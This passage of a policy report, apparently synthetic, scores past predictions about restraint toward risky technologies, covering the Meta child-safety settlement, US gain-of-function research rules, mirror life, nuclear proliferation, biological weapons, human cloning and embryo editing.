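The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the money over ten years. That averages $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them.

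### How much harm social media causes

Two decades of light regulation were a reasonable response to weak evidence if social media does little harm, but reckless if it does a lot. Correlations between social media use and unhappiness among teenagers cannot establish how much harm it does, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early history. The company opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that got it earlier and later. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). But Facebook then had no phone app and, for most of that time, no news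 feed, so the result may not apply to today's platforms.

Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram, some for six weeks and others for one. In a 2025 paper covering more than 35,000 people, they reported that leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. The participants were adults, and most of their friends stayed on the platforms, so the experiment could not show what would happen if a whole school gave them up.

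Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee accepted that social media could harm some young people, and it did not conclude that social media was safe.

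These findings conflict less than they seem to. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile, which hardly anyone would notice. But if 10% of teenagers had symptoms that needed treatment, and social media worsened everyone's symptoms by that amount, the share needing treatment would rise to about 11.1%, assuming symptoms follow a bell curve. That is roughly 110,000 more teenagers out of 10 million. The average harm is probably real but small, though it may be much larger for some children. The evidence justified testing and inexpensive precautions earlier than companies and governments adopted them, but it supports a general ban less strongly.

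### Why caution came late

As with leaded gasoline, any harm from social media was spread thinly over many people and hard to trace to its source. A doctor treating an anxious teenager cannot tell whether the cause is Instagram, school or something at home.

Social media also spread before anyone had measured its effects. Braghieri and colleagues published their study about eighteen years after Facebook opened. By then nearly every student used social media, so researchers had few non-users left to compare them with. Companies could have run large experiments on their own users much earlier, but they had no obligation to study harm or publish what they found.

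Restraint would also have cost the companies money. Facebook's revenue came mostly from advertising, and a teenager who stopped scrolling after an hour saw fewer advertisements. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but Meta had nothing else to sell to make up for the lost hours. A company that imposed limits alone also risked losing users to its rivals, which may explain why Meta made part of its settlement payment depend on YouTube and TikTok. That condition also benefits Meta by imposing the same costs on its competitors.

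### Scorecard

The 1995 predictions have no lag because Prodigy was already screening messages and shops were already selling blocking software. Cox and Barton did not say outright that services would screen users' posts, but their argument depends on it, so this report scores it as a prediction.

For privacy, the lag starts in November 2011 with the FTC's charges against Facebook. For Facebook's two promises, it ends in June 2018, the earliest the sharing could have stopped. The 2014 promise is rated "right but late" because Facebook missed even the April 2015 cutoff it had given developers by more than three years. For child safety, the lag starts in September 2021, when the company's research became public. It ends about four years later in Australia, but in the United States the settlement's protections have not yet been shown to work. The Virginia attorney general's prediction rests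 on Meta's promise, so it is not scored separately.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Cox and Joe Barton, August 1995 | Services freed from liability will screen offensive material | Not stated | Limiting use | None | Partly right |
| Ron Wyden, August 1995 | The market will give parents the tools they need to protect children online | "Is going to" | Limiting use | None | Partly right |
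| Facebook, November 2011 | It will not mislead users about how it shares their information | Not stated | Keeping rules in force | At least 6.5 years | Wrong |
| 45% of Pew's respondents, 2013 to 2014 | A trusted privacy-rights system will exist by 2025 | Not stated | Limiting use | More than 13 years | Wrong |
| 55% of Pew's respondents, 2013 to 2014 | No such system will exist by 2025 | Not stated | Limiting use | More than 13 years | Right |
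| Facebook, April 2014 | It will stop letting apps collect information about users' friends | Not stated | Stopping on evidence of harm | At least 6.5 years | Right but late |
| Meta, August 2026 | It will limit children's use of Facebook and Instagram and strengthen age checks | Not stated | Limiting use | About 5 years so far | Still open |

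## Gain-of-function research on viruses, 2011 to 2026

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* applies the term to any genetic mutation with that effect, which would include the changes Genentech made to bacteria so they would produce insulin. Governments regulate a much narrower class of experiments, those likely to make a dangerous germ spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines and drugs. US officials have redefined that class four times since 2014.

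### A sixty-day pause that lasted a year

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams announced they had made strains that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. On December 20 the US government followed the advice of its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the teams' main conclusions (Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012)).

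Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on January 20, 2012. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), it covered experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as work with the strains already known to spread between ferrets. In their letter, which The Independent quoted, the signatories stressed the benefits to public health and described the worry about an escape as "a perceived fear", without conceding that the work was too dangerous.

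"It's a pity that it has come to this," Fouchier said in an interview quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. He acknowledged that the pause's organizers were concerned the government might stop the research. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had also feared outside regulation. NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded both studies, praised the researchers for showing "great responsibility and flexibility".

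The 60 days ran out in March 2012, but the pause continued until January 2013. Meanwhile, the biosecurity board changed its mind about publication, and both journals printed the studies in full. By October the leading researchers wanted the pause to end. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed out that Dutch advisers still considered the Rotterdam laboratory's precautions appropriate. Canada's public health agency, by contrast, required the highest level of containment for such viruses.

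The researchers said they ended the pause because its aims had been met in some countries and were "close to being met in others" (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*). They asked scientists in countries that had not yet set conditions, including the United States, to keep waiting. The US government released its new policies on February 21, 2013 (Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The pause lasted about six times as long as the researchers had promised, though it covered only one kind of experiment.

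### How dangerous the experiments are

Supporters of the research say it shows which changes would make an animal virus dangerous to people, so that health officials could watch for those changes in samples from birds and prepare vaccines in advance. Critics say that an escaped virus could kill people who never agreed to the risk, and that published results might help someone make a weapon. They also doubt that a virus in nature would change the way one in a laboratory does.

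The two sides disagree sharply about the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby began with the rate of accidental infections in American high-containment laboratories, which was about two per 1,000 years of laboratory operation. They multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely, and got roughly one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. They estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

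Fouchier replied in 2015 that the record of other laboratories did not apply to his own. After allowing for its extra precautions, he estimated that an accident there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate depends on the precautions working almost perfectly and independently of one another, which seems optimistic when people have to operate them. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for the best laboratories, but even a far lower risk could outweigh modest scientific benefits, because a pandemic can kill millions of people.

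### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories disclosed a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy, but officials set no date.

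The pause lasted until December 2017. The New York Times counted 21 affected projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. Some of the exempted researchers were developing animals for testing MERS treatments, work that few critics had meant to stop. The biosecurity board advised in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

### Three reviews in five years

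The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, introduced a review system in December 2017. It covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a germ that could cause a pandemic. Collins lifted the funding pause and said he was "confident" that the new process would help keep such research safe and responsible.

By January 2023 HHS had reviewed only three proposals, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The NIH had referred all three, and HHS's recommendations on them were not binding (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). Officials had been applying the phrase "reasonably anticipated" for five years without an agreed standard, and GAO recommended that HHS write down what it meant, according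 to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

Three reviews would be reasonable if only three proposals met the definition, but the HHS reviewers could examine only what the funding agency chose to send them, and the public could not check those choices. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against this research, reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the biosecurity board also found that the NIH referred few projects and that its internal process was vague.

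The NIH funded bat virus research in Wuhan, China, and whether this counted as gain-of-function research depended on the definition. The agency had decided that the experiments fell outside the review system because the viruses were not known to infect people. In May 2024, NIH deputy director Lawrence Tabak told a congressional committee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but that such work was common and not the kind covered by the rules. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Some people suspect a laboratory accident, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

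### The rules of May 2024

The pandemic and concern about the Wuhan studies led the White House to tighten the rules in May 2024. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. The new rules covered research on extinct viruses such as the 1918 flu but exempted work on countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs (The Dispatch).

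Lipsitch, who had criticized government policy for years, gave the new version an A minus. He called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still learn little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who had warned against impeding useful virus research, thought the policy's success would depend on how health officials interpreted it (Zimmer and Mueller 2024).

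The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order to replace it on May 5, so officials never got to interpret it. Two days after the order, the NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 rules (NIH's *Implementation Update*).

### The executive order and its missed deadlines

Trump's order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. The NIH immediately stopped accepting applications for such work. In June 2025, it gave grant holders less than two weeks to report any work that might qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Agencies paused 40 projects that year.

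Officials were much slower to write the permanent rules. The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office approved a replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The order also set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research done without federal money. According to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working group had yet to explore that question.

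New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which could be used to build a virus, were due within 90 days. The NIH published its guidance on the rules in November 2026. The rules apply only to researchers with federal funding (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

Suspended research projects could not resume until officials issued the rules, so a missed deadline prolonged the restraint and held up scientists whose work may have been harmless. Delay over leaded gasoline had the opposite effect, because it kept the product on sale.

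### The ban of July 2026

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research with any "biological agent" if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. A project that might produce such an outcome can receive federal money only after an independent board confirms that it does not meet the definition of banned research.

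Under the US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research, what counts as banned depends partly on weighing possible benefits to medicine against possible harm, although the NIH's director called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). Scientists make the first judgment about their own proposals, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they declare that the rules do not apply.

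The table shows how the definition changed and how many projects each version reached.

| Rules | Research covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | 21, of which 10 later resumed |
| 2017 review system | Work "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pandemic germs | 3 reviewed by January 2023 |
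| May 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | None, because it never took effect |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent, judged by the possible outcome | 40 paused in 2025 |

These figures do not measure safety. About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some antibody studies also stopped. The 2017 definition was narrow enough for officials to overlook risky work, while the 2025 definition covered research with little chance of starting a pandemic.

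Critics of the earlier rules were not satisfied either. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thought the policy was meant to chill all kinds of research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers wanted investment in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

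The new document defines research with "the potential" for a dangerous outcome more clearly than the 2017 rules did. Experts would have to see a "non-trivial likelihood" of that outcome, not merely a technical possibility. But the "consequences" it counts include trade losses and the spread of hazardous information, so two careful reviewers could still disagree about the same project.

One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17, 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the NIH's guidance as awaited and the flagged research as paused. The ban does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money. The policy only encourages them to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances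 of federal funding later.

Outsiders may still find it hard to check how well the reviews work. In a 2026 audit, GAO found that HHS agencies generally assessed experiments' risks and the precautions against those risks, but did not always share key information about the reviews with the public.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. *Mirror life* would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread through people's bodies and the environment (Gizmodo).

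In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and urged funders not to support attempts. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. The biologist John Glass later said that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

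Nearly 100 experts signed a similar statement in February 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. In its report on the statement, ECOticias cited an estimate that mirror organisms were 10 to 20 years away and might cost about $500 million to develop. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed.

These are mostly statements about what people should do, which are weaker than promises backed by penalties. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research organization, still listed a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as things to negotiate. The July 2026 US ban on federal funding covers the creation of mirror organisms, but no government had outlawed such research by that September, according to Huxiu. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026 (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

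A signatory would clearly breach the 2025 statement by building a self-reproducing mirror cell without first convincing other scientists that it was safe. Making individual mirror molecules for use as drugs would not breach it, because molecules cannot reproduce by themselves. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, is a harder case because it could help manufacture medicines but would also be a major step toward a mirror organism. If a company that had never signed created mirror life, the world would still face the danger even though no signatory had breached the statement.

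Nobody has decided who would judge whether the evidence of safety is convincing, a question Kehoe's pledge on leaded gasoline also left open. Researchers have given up relatively little so far by holding back, since no one can yet make a mirror organism or sell one. The commitments will be harder to keep if the cost of making one falls or a valuable use appears.

### Scorecard

For the first three predictions, the lag starts in December 2011, when the US government asked the journals to withhold details of the ferret studies. It ends a month later with the researchers' own pause or, for the government's rules, with the 2014 funding pause. For the government's later predictions, the lag starts in January 2023, when GAO and the biosecurity board exposed the gaps in the review system, and ends with the suspension of funding in mid-2025. Mirror life has no lag because the scientists acted before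 anyone could make it.

Collins's prediction is rated "partly right" because HHS did review some dangerous research, but too few proposals reached it and the standard was too vague to justify his confidence. The May 2024 pledge is rated "wrong" because the particular system of review that the government promised never began, although the government later stopped more research than it had planned.

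The mirror-life statement is scored as a pledge because people who say nobody should build something imply that they won't build it themselves. The scorecard has no prediction of recklessness because critics of gain-of-function research mostly predicted accidents rather than how people would behave.

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Test | Lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
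| Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers, January 2012 | They will pause H5N1 transmission experiments for 60 days | Not stated | Limiting use | About 1 month | Right |
| US government, October 2014 | It will not fund new experiments of certain kinds until it has adopted a policy on them | Not stated | Testing before use | About 3 years | Right |
| Francis Collins of the NIH, December 2017 | The new review process will help keep the research safe and responsible | "Confident" | Testing before use | About 3 years | Partly right |
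| US government, May 2024 | Agencies will review a wider range of experiments under new rules from May 2025 | Not stated | Testing before use | About 2.5 years | Wrong |
| US government, May 2025 | It will revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days | Not stated | Limiting use | About 2.5 years | Right but late |
| US government, July 2026 | It will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research | Not stated | Keeping rules in force | About 2.5 years | Still open |
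| Signatories of the mirror-life statement, February 2025 | They will not create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it is safe | Not stated | Testing before use | None | Still open |

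## Nuclear weapons and human cloning, where recklessness was predicted

Most of the predictions scored so far were predictions of caution, the top row of the two-by-two table. Many well-informed people predicted recklessness, the bottom row, with nuclear weapons and human cloning, and most of what they feared has not happened.

### Forecasts of nuclear spread and nuclear war

In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, warned an audience of American scientists about the nuclear arms race. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled the warning as a "mathematical certainty" of thermonuclear war within the decade unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Nobody seemed to find this exaggerated at the time. Snow's speech was less specific than that. He said that if the arms race continued and more countries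 joined it, then within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off", through accident, folly or madness. An accidental explosion, and not only a war, would therefore have proved him right.

President Kennedy was more tentative. When a reporter asked in 1963 whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). There were four at the time. He also saw a possibility of 15 to 25 at some point in the 1970s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of such forecasts, describes these figures as numbers of new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving the total.

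A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. According to Yusuf, McNamara rated most of these countries' motivation as low or unclear, a qualification that Kennedy left out.

The US intelligence agencies issued their own secret forecast that June. CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) found that eight countries, besides the four that already had the bomb, could afford to build one within ten years, but only China had started. It forecast that Israel would probably try unless outsiders deterred it, and listed the other six, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany, as "possible but unlikely" candidates. Two of the eight countries differed from those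 in McNamara's forecast and the conclusion was much more reassuring, although Yusuf treats it as a repeat of his.

The agencies' predictions held up well. China tested a bomb in October 1964, close to the date they considered most likely, and Israel probably had one by 1967. None of the other six built a bomb within the ten years, though India tested a nuclear device eleven months after that period ended. By 1975 the world had at most seven nuclear powers, including Israel and India, rather than 15 or 20.

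Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

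The Harvard Crimson (2007) quotes Schelling as saying that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had succeeded far more than "anyone could have possibly expected". But the intelligence agencies had expected something similar, and so had the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox. In 1962 they predicted that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada would keep choosing not to build the bomb, which proved true of Sweden and Canada. Beaton became more pessimistic after China's nuclear test. In 1966 he wrote that eight more countries could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, but only two of those he named, Pakistan and South Africa, ever did.

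The more pessimistic forecasters mostly assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would want to. A 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to conclude that twelve countries could build them within five years. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that no country able to make atomic weapons had "resisted the temptation". But by Beaton and Maddox's estimate, Canada had by then been able to make them for three years and had chosen not to.

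### Why so few countries built the bomb

Cost deterred some countries, but it cannot explain why the richest ones held back. According to the 1963 estimate, a minimal program making one or two bombs a year would have cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. West Germany had spent about $385 million on civilian nuclear work in the previous seven years, so it could have afforded such a program. Canada would have needed only one or two years to test a device once it decided to. A force that could threaten a superpower would have cost far more. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear program, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. A country that could afford only a few crude bombs might reasonably have seen little point in them.

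Alliances gave several countries less reason to want a bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and the 1963 estimate warned that German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans stopped believing the promise. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits these commitments, along with treaties and the threat of sanctions, with helping to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Relying on an ally's nuclear weapons is a limited kind of restraint, though, because the country still gets some of the protection its own bomb would provide.

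Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce the weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections (CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*). However, countries that didn't want a bomb had little reason not to join, so members might have behaved the same way without the treaty.

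Researchers have tried to separate these effects. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the others found mixed results or no clear relationship. In the most careful of them, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member a 1.14% chance. If those rates held for ten years, about 50% of non-members would pursue the bomb, compared with 11% of members. Hidden motives would have to be very important to reverse a difference that large. But governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so some of the difference probably reflects restraint that would have happened without the treaty.

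### Taboo and luck

These explanations are about who has nuclear weapons, but Schelling was more interested in why nobody has used them since 1945, and he gave much of the credit to a taboo. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to remove it. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and pointed to 19 years without their use.

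The best evidence for a taboo comes from wars against countries that could not strike back with nuclear weapons, because fear of retaliation by the enemy cannot explain why nuclear weapons were not used. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan, and Schelling never heard anyone discuss whether it might use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat. A taboo explains less about the early years, since Schelling did not recall American officials worrying much about setting a precedent during the Korean War.

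Luck also played a part. In January 1961, weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 counts heavily against Snow's certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk was small. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would still be about 44%. At 5% a year, it would be less than 2%.

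The restraint may also be weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the world's total number of warheads to start rising again. In May, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has made the strongest case that nuclear weapons spread much less than predicted because American officials feared the predictions would come true. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes his finding that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving toward a bomb after China's nuclear test. American pressure helped stop all but India.

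The United States could easily have chosen to help more countries get nuclear weapons. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, describes a 1961 State Department memo that recommended helping India test a bomb before China did. After the Chinese test, a senior diplomat suggested a pool of nuclear weapons that India and Japan could draw on. A government committee rejected this approach in early 1965, partly because it expected one new nuclear state to lead to another. The State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* said a major effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". President Johnson ordered work on a nonproliferation program that June, and the NPT was ready for signature in 1968.

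There are two good reasons for doubt. Officials may have used the fear of nuclear dominoes to justify a policy they already wanted, and Miller admits that it is hard to tell such a pretext from real fear. The intelligence agencies had also predicted, before the policy changed, that India and Japan would probably not build a bomb just because China had one. Much of the restraint might therefore have happened without the warnings.

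Warnings can also backfire. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that calling the spread of nuclear weapons unavoidable gives governments an excuse to acquire them. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, accuses American experts of persistently reading nuclear history in a biased way that limits the policies governments consider. On balance, the warnings probably prevented a few additional nuclear states, but not the ten or more needed to fulfill Kennedy's forecast.

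### The biological weapons treaty and the Soviet program

In November 1969, by contrast, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. It had destroyed its stockpile by 1973, apart from a small amount of shellfish toxin that CIA staff kept against orders.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promised "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, but a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for any army to want, which was partly why they expected countries to keep the treaty.

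The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty but secretly expanded its program soon after signing. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people before one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed and ordered a halt, though the US government has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive program.

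Western governments had assumed that other countries shared their low opinion of biological weapons, and they had no good way to check. Scientists could detect illegal CFC production by measuring the air and nuclear tests by measuring ground vibrations, but a plant that grows anthrax can look much like a vaccine factory.

### A cloned child

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had taken a cell from a ewe's udder and fused it with an egg whose DNA they had removed. It took 277 such eggs to produce one lamb.

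Some people promised to do the same with humans. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced in December 1997 that he would clone a person before Congress could ban it. In January 2001 two fertility specialists, Panos Zavos and Severino Antinori, said they expected to produce a cloned baby within about two years. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. The company never let independent scientists test her DNA and never proved that she existed.

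Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, but the US Congress never passed a federal ban, so law alone cannot explain the absence of human clones. Cloning was also biologically difficult, but it has become less so. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers.

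Weak demand was probably the greater obstacle to cloning. Infertile couples mostly want a child related to both of them, which ordinary fertility treatment can often provide with far less risk. Most scientists refused to attempt cloning because they expected miscarriages and deformed babies. This was real restraint, though they gave up little by refusing.

### Edited embryos

Embryo editing has more potential customers than cloning. The gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and a change made in an early embryo can pass to that person's descendants. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies sponsored an international summit in Washington, led by David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar. The summit's organizers declared that it would be "irresponsible" to use edited embryos to create children until the safety problems were solved and society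 broadly agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect against HIV, and the clinic could already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm. Several American scientists had known about the plan but had not warned about it publicly. David Baltimore called it "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

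A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. Scientists did not rush to copy him, but in 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were pursuing embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether the technique could be safe. That May, three gene-therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium.

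US law has blocked clinical trials of embryo editing since the end of 2015, but only through a clause that Congress must renew each year, and a company could move to a country with looser rules. Companies pursuing the technology had not announced any pregnancies by the end of 2025. Restraint will be harder to maintain than it was with cloning, because parents might pay a great deal to spare their children a disease.

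### When one defector is enough

He Jiankui broke the rule, but most scientists kept following it. Each scientist who held back still protected the children that scientist might have harmed. With mirror life, a single release could endanger everyone, even if most scientists held back. Similarly, a country can give up nuclear power while its neighbors build reactors, but it could not opt out if another country used geoengineering to cool the whole planet.

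Restraint can also collapse when one country breaks it and gives others a reason to follow, but in two cases countries that had another way to protect themselves held back. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, Japan and South Korea, which had the most to fear, stayed under American protection instead of building their own bombs. When the Soviet germ weapons program became known, the United States and Britain did not restart theirs, since they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

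Countries might be more likely to copy the use of a nuclear weapon than the building of one. Schelling asked whether the taboo against use would have recovered if Truman had used the bomb against Chinese troops in Korea, and said nobody knows. The horror might have strengthened the taboo, or generals might have learned that the weapon worked.

A prediction that someone, somewhere, will break a rule also comes true more easily than Kennedy's forecast about nuclear weapons. It takes only one person, such as He Jiankui, whereas Kennedy's numbers required about a dozen governments to make the same expensive decision.

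### Scorecard

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, 25 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Restraint in using the weapons came without a lag, since nobody has used them in war since August 1945. The Soviet Union had pledged to give up biological weapons, but Yeltsin's order to end the program came only in 1992, 13 years after the anthrax leak of 1979. Governments began restricting human cloning within months of the announcement of Dolly the sheep, and the US Congress blocked trials of embryo editing within a year of the first editing experiments on human embryos.

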